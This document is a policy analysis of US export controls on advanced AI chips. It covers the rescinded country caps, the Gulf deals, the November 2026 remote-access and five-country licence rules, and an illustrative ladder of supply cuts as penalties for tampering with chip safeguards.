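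A new president could also abandon a penalty. If a supplier imposes a three-year cut at a random point in a four-year presidential term, there is a 75% chance that an inauguration will fall within it, compared with 25% for a one-year cut. Presidents are sometimes re-elected, and a new one may keep the cut, but a buyer who expects a more generous successor will treat a long penalty as shorter than its official length. A punished country would then have a reason to lobby and wait, as Tier 2 governments did in early 2025.

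### No results to measure

The country caps never operated. No country had to stop importing chips because it had reached 790 million TPP, and BIS never had to refuse an order on that ground or decide what to do about a country over its limit. It is therefore impossible to know whether companies would have split their orders among countries, or how many would have accepted the security conditions to get a higher ceiling.

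The smuggling figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether caps would have reduced smuggling, because they come from a period without caps and there is no comparable period with them. Even if BIS had enforced the Framework, an effect on smuggling might have been hard to detect. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips diverted to China is so wide that a figure one-third below its central estimate would still fall well inside it.

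Deterrence is even more uncertain. Because the caps were not penalties, even a full three years under them would mainly have shown how countries respond to scarcity. To learn whether the threat of a smaller supply discourages tampering, BIS would have had to tie part of a country's allocation to its conduct and detect breaches reliably enough to tell whether they became less common.

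## What replaced the country caps?

For most of the countries the Framework would have capped, nothing replaced the caps. A company in Poland or Switzerland can again buy any number of advanced AI chips without a licence, as long as it doesn't belong to a company from an arms-embargoed country or rent large amounts of computing power to one. The Trump administration brought back quantity limits only for particular buyers. It rationed H200s to China and negotiated with Gulf governments over very large orders. In November 2026 it introduced licence requirements for data centres with Chinese customers and for five countries where it thought diversion was likely.

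### The Gulf agreements

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their agreement on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would rescind the Framework. They planned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5,000 megawatts. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. About 100,000 a year would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

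The published security terms were general. The Emirati government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

In the same week, Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, followed by several hundred thousand chips over five years. The Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and later raised this to almost $1 trillion. That promise covered far more than data centres, so it matched the chips less closely than the Emirati promise did.

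The Commerce Department then released chips in smaller amounts. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At the rating used earlier, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, or 2.7 country caps. Under the Framework, an approved national company could have had 120,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026 and 170,000 by that spring. G42's limit was therefore about what it could have had by qualifying for approved status.

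Approving chips in instalments also gives a supplier an easy way to punish a buyer. If G42 expects 100,000 chips a year and has approval for 35,000, officials can respond to a breach by delaying the next application. But G42 might not be able to tell the punishment from a slow review, in which case it would learn little from it.

### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have extended this kind of bargaining to other countries. The requirements would have become stricter at two purchase sizes, 1,000 and 200,000 GB300 chips. For the largest purchases, the host government might have had to invest in American AI infrastructure or give security guarantees.

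The lower threshold equalled about 3,800 H100s, more than twice what the Framework let a buyer import each year as a small order. The upper threshold equalled about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the cap for one country. The world's largest AI data centre had roughly that capacity two months later.

The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the Framework. Under both the draft and the Framework, buyers would have had to meet more requirements as quantities grew. But a buyer who passed one of the draft's thresholds would have faced more conditions, while a Tier 2 country that reached its cap under the Framework would have been refused more chips. BIS never issued the draft, and the rule it published in November has neither threshold.

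### The remote-access rule

The November rule deals with a different problem. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 arms-embargoed countries.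 The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, so a data centre could rent these companies at most two of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks without exceeding it.

Lawyers describe the count slightly differently. National Law Review (2026) refers to access by "a company", while WilmerHale refers to the access that such companies receive, which suggests a combined total. A supplier that rented 100 H100s at one site to each of ten Chinese customers would need a licence if the chips were counted together, but not if each customer were counted separately.

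BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000. No site exceeds the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across the sites, but it could run finished models on them. If its software balanced the work between the sites, BIS might treat them as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they sell to these customers separate from the rest.

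Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by using an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. BIS exempts systems that only rank or suggest products, services or content, if the supplier files a report. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent chips to recommend products but not to run a chatbot. This exemption is uncertain because, as Katten points out, the introduction to the rule gives operators of recommendation systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

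The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. BIS therefore doesn't have to identify the Chinese customer itself. Few exporters will want to ship under that presumption, so a data centre that keeps its customer list secret risks losing its supplier.

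WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies run, but The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites an earlier report that BIS would exempt American operators who blocked users in embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the agency hasn't explained which factors will decide them.

### Chips that are already installed

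BIS controls chips that are already installed by treating a change of use as a transfer. Suppose a data centre in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for Thai customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks, and even if someone else imported them. For new shipments made without a licence, the supplier has to warn the buyer about this requirement.

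Data centres that already served such customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Public comments close on 19 January, so BIS will have about four weeks to act on objections before the deadline. The transition applies to "significant" amounts of computing power, but BIS didn't define "significant" in that provision. A&O Shearman writes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500 adds that BIS hasn't explained what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence by the deadline.

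The threatened penalty is a restriction on future exports, so its deterrent effect depends on how many more chips the operator plans to buy. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. If it plans to buy another 5,000, it risks losing five times as many chips as it rents out. If it plans to buy only 500, it risks losing half as many as it rents out, and may prefer to keep its customer.

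BIS also claimed that an older rule already covered some of this business. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company from an arms-embargoed country. BIS now argues that this always included chips in third countries if such a company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 H100s in a data centre with 1,000. That is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the supplier still needs a licence under the older rule, because the company uses 60% of the data centre's computing power.

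BIS advised companies that had broken the older rule to report themselves. National Law Review criticised this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules. A company that followed the earlier advice would now be reporting something it had thought was legal. Punishing that company could not have deterred its original decision, and would make other companies less willing to trust official advice.

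The legal basis of the new control is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its authority, operators would have much less to fear, and some may already be taking the threat less seriously for that reason.

### Licences for five countries

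The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's business. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500. BIS considers applications case by case. Its criteria, according to National Law Review, are the effect on US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement.

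Buyers in these countries are in a weaker position than those in some countries that already needed licences. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes approval for two older groups of countries, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia. A separate rule of July 2026, whose title refers to "enhanced favorable treatment" for the Emirates, gives that country a presumption of approval too. The rule doesn't exempt Emirati data centres from the limit on Chinese customers.

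US companies don't need the five-country licence if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parent companies, the end users, and the model, quantity and TPP of the chips. Oracle can therefore keep expanding its data centre in Indonesia without licences, while an Indonesian or Japanese company building one nearby would need them. Between these reports and the licence applications, BIS will have a nearly complete count of the advanced chips lawfully entering each of the five countries. It hasn't set a ceiling on that count, but it will have most of the information needed to enforce one.

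A listed country also finds it harder to replace American chips with its own designs, because factories that make advanced chips now have fewer ways to show that a chip designed in one of the five countries is outside the controls. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers will also have immediate trouble unless BIS has already approved them.

### Do the licences punish misconduct?

The five-country measure has some features of a partial supply penalty. Most buyers in these countries needed no licence before November, which provides a baseline, and the new terms are worse than that but not a total denial. However, BIS did not accuse any of the five governments of a breach.

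*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the finding about the five countries. The rule's opening summary gives his conclusion, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", without citing an incident or a number of chips. The public evidence is strongest for Malaysia, where officials have seized servers, and Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. None of the large smuggling cases described earlier involved Brazil. High imports alone are weak evidence, because many of the chips in Southeast Asia were there to serve Chinese customers in a way that had seemed legal.

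BIS can also restrict a country because of risk, without finding misconduct. For example, it can require licences for Thailand because smugglers might use Thai companies, even if the Thai government has done nothing wrong. This may be a sensible precaution, but it deters governments only if they can lower their risk rating by acting differently.

The choice of countries gives governments little guidance on how to stay off the list. The Tech Portal notes that an earlier press report had also listed Norway and South Africa, which do not appear in the issued rule. The report may have been wrong, or officials may have changed their minds. In either case, the published finding does not explain why Norway was left off. BIS also issued the rule without taking comments first, so the five governments had no formal chance to respond to the finding before the rule took effect.

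The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary of the rule describes no procedure for removing one, so BIS would presumably have to amend its regulations to do that. In the meantime, the licensing criteria are the best guide to what a government could do. If Malaysia improved its export controls and worked more closely with BIS, officials could approve more of its applications. Supply could then depend on Malaysia's conduct without any change to the rule, but the Malaysian government would find it hard to see the connection unless BIS explained its decisions.

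The warning about evasion is closer to a country penalty. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several responses. Besides the import restrictions and Entity List additions mentioned earlier, these include new licence requirements for advanced chips, a lower status in the export control system, and temporary export bans on the people or companies involved. Licence requirements and a lower status would both reduce chip supply in steps. A country could move from no licence requirement to case-by-case review, and then to a presumption of denial.

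But BIS did not commit to that order or specify a response to any particular kind of evasion. It also left "tolerate" undefined. Malaysia's trade minister has admitted that his government doesn't know who imports the chips. An official in Washington could regard this as tolerance, or as a problem that American shipping records would help solve.

### Early responses

Malaysia has the clearest public response among the five. Its trade minister announced in the week before BIS released the rule that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. He then asked for an American list of buyers in December. These steps match the criteria for easier licensing, but the first came before the rule. Malaysia may have been trying to avoid the restrictions it expected, or reacting to the smuggling cases and pressure on its electricity supply.

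Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. The limits might push customers toward Chinese chips, as critics of the Framework had warned its caps would, though Chinese chips were already scarce in 2026. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes President Trump defending exports on the day of the announcement. "Selling the other chips is a good thing," he said, referring to chips below the most advanced.

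Some criticism concerned how the government made the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has to decide thousands of practical questions under a rule that other agencies wrote, and officials who disagree with the policy may grant licences generously or pursue few cases. By the start of December, the rule was in force as issued and comments were still open.

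### Negotiated and published limits

The Framework, the Gulf agreements and the five-country licences ration chips in different ways:

| | Framework's country caps | Gulf agreements | Five-country licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50,000 H100-equivalents for each country | Different for each buyer, released in instalments | No stated ceiling |
| How to get more | Security assurances, for up to double the cap | Investment and further approvals | Case-by-case approval |
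| American companies | Own limits on where they could build | Most of the chips reported for the Emirates | No licence if suppliers report |
| Published penalty for a country's misconduct | None | None | Possible measures, without amounts |

Published caps are easier to plan around than case-by-case review. Under the Framework, a company could have checked its host country's running total and known whether BIS would presume approval. Case-by-case review can stop projects even if BIS approves most applications. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on a building that is useless without chips, and will earn $140 million from it if they arrive. It will build only if the chance of approval is above 71%. If BIS approves 70% of applications and companies know this, none of them will start such a project, and the number of refusals will greatly understate the rule's effect.

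This advantage depends on the published rule lasting. The Framework set exact numbers for 2025 to 2027 but lasted only four months. A government may be more willing to keep a deal it has negotiated, because breaking it would mean losing something, such as a promised investment. The Emirates' reported 500,000 chips a year were less official than the Framework's caps, but G42 did receive an approval.

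Negotiation gives the supplier more bargaining power before the deal, but its advantage afterwards is less clear. If the United Arab Emirates is funding data centres in Texas, companies and politicians there will oppose any cut in chip supply that might make it withdraw the money. The United States can also threaten the investment, since the buyer could lose money it has already spent. Which side has more to lose depends on how much of the money has arrived and how many chips remain undelivered.

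The buyer also gains bargaining power from other countries' deals. Once the Emirates have a presumption of approval, Malaysia can ask for the same. Officials can refuse, but unless they give a reason that doesn't sound like favouritism, the refusal will look like a penalty for investing too little. That would weaken the message that access to chips depends on preventing diversion.

Uniform caps ignore a country's needs and record, though they seem fairer than negotiated amounts. Negotiated amounts can reflect both, but they favour governments that can pay. Saudi Arabia can promise hundreds of billions of dollars, which a poorer country with better safeguards cannot match. The November rule is more generous to most small countries because it leaves them without a cap, but it gives American companies an advantage over local competitors in the five listed countries.

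Countries with different allocations can still face equal penalties. If one country has negotiated 100,000 chips a year and another 1,000, a published penalty of 10% for the same breach would take 10,000 chips from the first and 100 from the second. Both would know the penalty in advance, and neither could get a smaller percentage by investing more. The supplier would also have to publish each country's normal allocation. Otherwise it could quietly lower the 100,000 before applying the penalty and still call the total reduction a 10% cut.

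## How could partial cuts be tied to a finding of tampering?

No government appears to have published a schedule of how many chips a buyer would lose for tampering. Researchers and legislators have worked out much more about how to detect a breach than about how to respond to one.

### Consequences in published proposals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways for governments to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty and deliberately left enforcement aside. In one design they cover, though, a secure processor monitors the AI chip from inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. This built-in penalty takes away the chips the owner tampered with but doesn't affect its future deliveries.

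Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a system that can stop any training run above an agreed size. For enforcement, they mention seizing illicit chips and fining data centres after a violation, but they give no amounts or time limits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call for escalation ladders that rivals know in advance. Their penalty is sabotage, from covert disruption of a training run to physical attacks on data centres, and the trigger is a state's attempt to dominate others through AI. Tampering is a far smaller offence than that, and withholding chips would be a far milder response than sabotage.

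The US Chip Security Act comes closest to covering tampering. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. On-site audits, statements from a trusted American operator, and location checks over a network would all qualify. The Commerce Department could require companies to report any failure to confirm a chip's location, including evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

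A breach of the act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides for fines, prison terms and bans on dealing in controlled goods. The enforcement clause does not tie tampering to any cut in a buyer's chip supply. The amendment also would not direct the department to require kill switches, so chips already abroad would presumably keep running. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes.

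In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened to cut supply to countries that tolerate evasion, but it didn't clearly define what would trigger the cuts, how large they would be or how long they would last.

### What should count as evidence?

Export law already lets officials act on less than proof. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the remote-access rule, a supplier "knows" of a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. Like the presumption against data centres that hide their customers, this puts the burden on the side that has the information. The same reasoning supports acting on an unexplained gap in a buyer's reports, because the buyer can easily count its own chips, and a supplier that waited for proof might keep delivering to a buyer that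 was hiding chips.

When few buyers tamper, most alarms are false. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Suppose a tampering detector were also right 95% of the time, and 20 of 1,000 data centres had tampered. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 honest ones. The supplier could reasonably inspect all 68, but if it cut their supply without inspecting, 72% of those it punished would be innocent.

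This favours sending inspectors in response to a reporting gap or an alarm, but requiring physical evidence that a second team can examine before imposing a lasting cut. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately, because counting chips requires access to the building but no new technology. They also expect whistleblowers to be effective. A bill that passed the US Senate would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But if the supplier punished tampering only by withholding chips, there would be no fine to share, and an engineer who reported the tampering would earn nothing.

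Chipmakers will hold some of the best evidence. Eastland reports that Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt software that can track its processors for government audits. Nvidia's industry association had earlier called tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could track chips, though the company did not confirm his account. Under a penalty ladder, Nvidia would lose sales whenever its software revealed tampering, so officials would need the raw records as well as the company's summary.

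### Should the company or its country answer?

The company that holds the chips is the obvious party to punish. It controls the building and hires the staff, and a supplier can stop its deliveries without affecting anyone else's. Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips, shows the appeal of this approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts reports that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. Even if that is correct, it implicates China more than Singapore, and a cut to Singapore's supply would have affected banks and universities with no connection to the company.

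But a company's owners can close it and start another under a different name. Only the host government can admit inspectors over the company's objections, open ownership records and prosecute the managers. That government may also have ordered the tampering. If the worst penalty is the loss of one company's supply, a government could treat such companies as expendable.

A workable rule might hold the company responsible for its own chips, and the country responsible only if its officials took part, obstructed the inspection, or failed to act within a set period, such as 90 days, of receiving the evidence. That would give "tolerating evasion" a definite meaning. The supplier would have to share enough evidence for the government to act on, which could expose intelligence sources. The supplier would also have to distinguish a government that won't act from one that can't because, for example,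 it has no list of chip importers.

The supplier could also tighten safeguards selectively. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department vary the required mechanisms by region and by party. A company with a poor record might have to accept quarterly audits while others in its region submitted written statements.

### Who should decide, and how much should be automatic?

The supplier's government can act quickly because it issues the licences and already has the intelligence, and the buyer cannot veto its decision. But the supplier's government also wants sales, investment and diplomatic favours, so the buyer may suspect that a finding of tampering is a bargaining move. Control can also shift within the government, as it did when the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule.

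An international body would be more credible to buyers. Ansari describes a proposal by Belfield for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither exists, and a supplier would hesitate to give foreign officials the details of its safeguards. Members could also delay a finding against an ally. As a compromise, an independent technical panel could decide whether someone altered the chips, with the buyer's expert present, and the supplier could decide the penalty.

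Legislators can provide another check. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Congress could use that power to stop officials from forgiving a breach too readily, but that power would not help a buyer who was wrongly refused a licence.

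If penalties follow automatically from a finding, exporters have less opportunity to lobby and the buyer can work out the penalty for a breach in advance. The self-destroying enclosure is the extreme case, because it acts without a human decision and allows no appeal. If false triggers destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a country with 200,000 chips would lose 200 a year without having done anything wrong. Officials with discretion can take account of an earthquake, a faulty batch of sensors or a prompt confession, but their decisions can also be influenced by an election.

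The supplier could announce a default penalty that takes effect 30 days after a confirmed finding unless the responsible official publishes reasons for reducing it. The schedule should also cover chips in transit. WilmerHale notes that the November rule let shipments already on their way proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. A supplier could make the same exception but subtract those chips from later deliveries, so that the total penalty stays the same.

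### How long should a cut last, and what restores supply?

With a fixed term, both sides know how large the penalty is, and the supplier cannot keep adding demands. But the buyer can wait out the term without repairing the safeguards. An open-ended cut gives the buyer a reason to repair them, but only if it believes that the supplier will then resume deliveries. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills going into the defence package, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. That ban isn't a penalty for a breach, and China could not shorten the 18 months by behaving well.

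The supplier can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum term and restoring supply earlier if the buyer meets published conditions. For tampering, these might be repair or replacement of every altered chip, a full count of the rest, and a year of clean inspections. Meeting the conditions must not depend on the supplier's goodwill, so inspectors would have to come within a set time of the buyer's request.

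A cut only delays the buyer's chips if the supplier eventually delivers all those it withheld, but if it never delivers them, the loss is permanent and the buyer has less reason to cooperate once the cut has begun. Delivering the withheld chips makes sense when an inspection clears the buyer. After confirmed tampering, the supplier could restore the normal rate of delivery but keep the chips it had already withheld.

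### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is the author's own illustration, with numbers chosen to show the arithmetic. It assumes that a country already has 200,000 H100-equivalents and is due another 100,000 a year, that deliveries arrive evenly through the year, and that no chips fail.

- **Unexplained reporting gap.** The supplier holds deliveries for up to three months while inspectors visit. If they find nothing wrong, it delivers everything it held.
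- **Confirmed tampering with a few chips.** The supplier withholds five times the affected computing power, once, from the company responsible. Here the company altered 500 H100s, so it loses 2,500.
- **Organised or repeated tampering.** The supplier halves the country's allocation for up to three years and limits it to chips no more powerful than the H200.
- **Refusal of inspection.** The supplier stops all deliveries until inspectors get in.

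The multiple of five is based on the assumption that inspectors detect at least a quarter of such breaches. At that rate, the expected loss is 1.25 times the computing power affected. The multiple would be too low if the buyer expected to gain much more from the altered chips than they were worth, for example by training a forbidden model.

| Finding | Missing after one year | Share of planned stock | Missing after three years | Share of planned stock |
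|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap, resolved in three months | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 500 altered chips | 2,500 | 0.8% | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Organised tampering | 50,000 | 17% | 150,000 | 30% |
| Refused inspection | 100,000 | 33% | 300,000 | 60% |

The planned stock is 300,000 after one year and 500,000 after three. The last two rows assume that the country makes no amends. If the supplier restored a quarter of the allocation after each clean year, a country penalised for organised tampering would lose 50,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 25,000 in the second and none in the third. Cooperation would therefore halve its total loss, from 150,000 to 75,000.

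The loss of computing work builds up more slowly, because the chips already installed keep running. The country had planned to use 1,050,000 H100-years over three years (one H100-year is the work of one H100 running for a year). A total cut-off removes 450,000, or 43%, and halving deliveries removes 225,000, or 21%. Even with no deliveries, the country's 200,000 H100-equivalents could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, if they worked as one cluster at 40% of their theoretical speed. The ladder therefore limits the country's growth much more than what it can do in the first few months after tampering.

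A newcomer would suffer more. If it started with 20,000 H100-equivalents, it would be 42% below its plan after a year at half supply.

The lower performance cap does not appear in the table because the quota is in H100-equivalents. The country could take its remaining 50,000 as about 50,000 H200s, whereas without the cap it could have taken about 22,000 B200s. It gets the same theoretical computing power but needs about 2.3 times as many chips and more networking to connect them. If the supplier counted physical chips instead, the penalty would be far harsher. A country due 44,000 B200s that received 22,000 H200s would lose 78% of its new computing power, so the published ladder has to state whether it counts H100-equivalents or physical chips.

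Some designs could also restrict chips that are already installed. Ansari describes security blocks that would let a chip run only while it had a usage allowance, which each authorised computation would reduce. If such chips existed, a supplier could halve the allowance when renewing it. For a country with 200,000 chips, that would immediately remove as much computing power as a year without deliveries. However, the design still needs research, and a buyer that had disabled one safeguard might disable this one too. The supplier could also disrupt hospitals and power companies that depended on the chips, so many governments would refuse to buy them.

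### Innocent users

A cut to a whole country punishes many people who had no part in the breach. Suppose the company that organised the tampering was due 20,000 of the country's 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the supplier halves every buyer's order, the offender loses 10,000 and the others lose 40,000. If the supplier makes the same total cut but takes the offender's whole share first, the others still lose 30,000. A ban on the company alone would not reduce the others' orders.

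A country-wide cut is easiest to defend when the government organised the tampering. If the penalty fell on only one state company, the government could replace the lost chips by taking them from other buyers, so the penalty might have little effect. Universities and businesses that lose chips may also press the government to admit inspectors. But they may have little influence, may blame the foreign supplier, or, in a country without free elections, may be afraid to complain. Punishing them for something they can't change is hard to justify as a deterrent and even harder to justify as fair.

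The supplier could reserve some of the remaining 50,000 chips, for example 10,000, for hospitals, universities and small companies. This would guarantee those users a supply without changing the total cut. Inspectors would have to check that the government had not taken the chips over, which would be hard in a country that has just hidden tampering from them. It would probably be safer to give the same users remote access to computing time in another country's data centres, which the supplier could stop if someone misused it. This would not suit a hospital whose patient records must stay in the country, and it would require an exception to any rule against renting computing power to the punished country.

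### A wrong finding

If inspectors clear the buyer after three months, the held deliveries arrive at once, and the country has lost about 3,100 H100-years, or just over 1% of the computing it had planned for the year. A loss that small makes a delay a reasonable response to weak evidence, though a company with a new building and no chips to put in it would suffer more than the national average.

A mistaken finding of organised tampering does much more harm. If an appeal succeeds after a year, the supplier can deliver the 50,000 missing H100-equivalents, but the country will already have lost 25,000 H100-years, a tenth of its plan for that year. The supplier could make this up by delivering 25,000 of the next year's H100-equivalents a year early. Promising this compensation in advance would give the supplier a reason to check its evidence carefully and an accused buyer a reason to appeal instead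 of retaliating.

Large countries will have more false alarms because they have more data centres. If each of 200 sites had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, independently of the others, the country would have an 87% chance of at least one that year. "Repeated tampering" should therefore mean confirmed findings against the same operator. Otherwise a country with many honest data centres would eventually have its supply halved.

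### A supplier unwilling to lose sales

The penalty for 500 altered chips would cost the seller $62.5 million in revenue at about $25,000 per H100, the price used in the earlier estimate for a country cap. Halving the allocation would cost $1.25 billion a year, and a cut-off $2.5 billion. The full allocation of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.4% of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, so the company could sell those chips elsewhere while other customers are waiting. The supplier state could put the withheld chips into a public queue for those customers, which would give them a reason to support the penalty. If demand slumped, there would be no queue and the seller would have more reason to resist.

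Company pressure is a real obstacle. Nvidia led the successful lobbying to strip the 2025 defence bill of a measure giving American customers priority, Eastland reports. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, President Trump lobbied the board directly and the company reinstated the executive after 11 days, according to Lau and colleagues. A president who is that close to a chipmaker may hesitate to halve its sales to a valued customer. But Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so the relationship does not rule out restrictions.

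The ladder of penalties is most credible for small breaches. A government that would never give up $2.5 billion a year over 500 altered chips might give up $62.5 million. But for a refused inspection, the ladder has the same credibility problem as any threat to cut off supply entirely.

### Rival suppliers

The main supplier outside the reach of US export law is China, and a twentieth of Huawei's expected 2026 output would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If the punished country could buy that much every year, its losses under the ladder would shrink:

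| Penalty | Yearly loss without a rival | Yearly loss with a rival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved allocation | 50,000 | 6,000 | 88% |
| Total cut-off | 100,000 | 56,000 | 44% |

These figures overstate the relief, because Huawei's chips are scarce and harder to use for training. Even so, a rival can make up for a partial cut long before it can make up for a total one. The rival's chips would also lack the American safeguards, so the supplier would see less of what the country was doing than it did before the penalty.

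The supplier could ask other chip-producing governments not to replace what it withholds. They could pledge to sell a punished buyer no more than they did in the year before the breach. Each government would keep its existing business and give up only extra sales, which is easier to accept than a joint embargo. The governments could check the pledge against export records, at least for lawful trade. They would presumably also want a say in the finding of tampering, since it would require them to turn away customers.

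Waiting for allies delays a penalty, but a supplier that acts alone gives competitors a chance to take its customers. Eastland reports that the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment in the same defence package, would have American officials negotiate with key allies for a period and then impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. The deadline gives allies a reason to agree, though they may resent it. Tampering penalties could have a similar deadline, with deliveries delayed briefly while the governments talked.

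China is unlikely to help enforce an American finding, but it might accept a treaty that required safeguards on both countries' chips and required both suppliers to withhold chips from a buyer that tampered with either kind. Each side would have to trust the other's inspectors or a common body. Without such an agreement, foreign competition could weaken the safeguards. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers could not deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The department would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.
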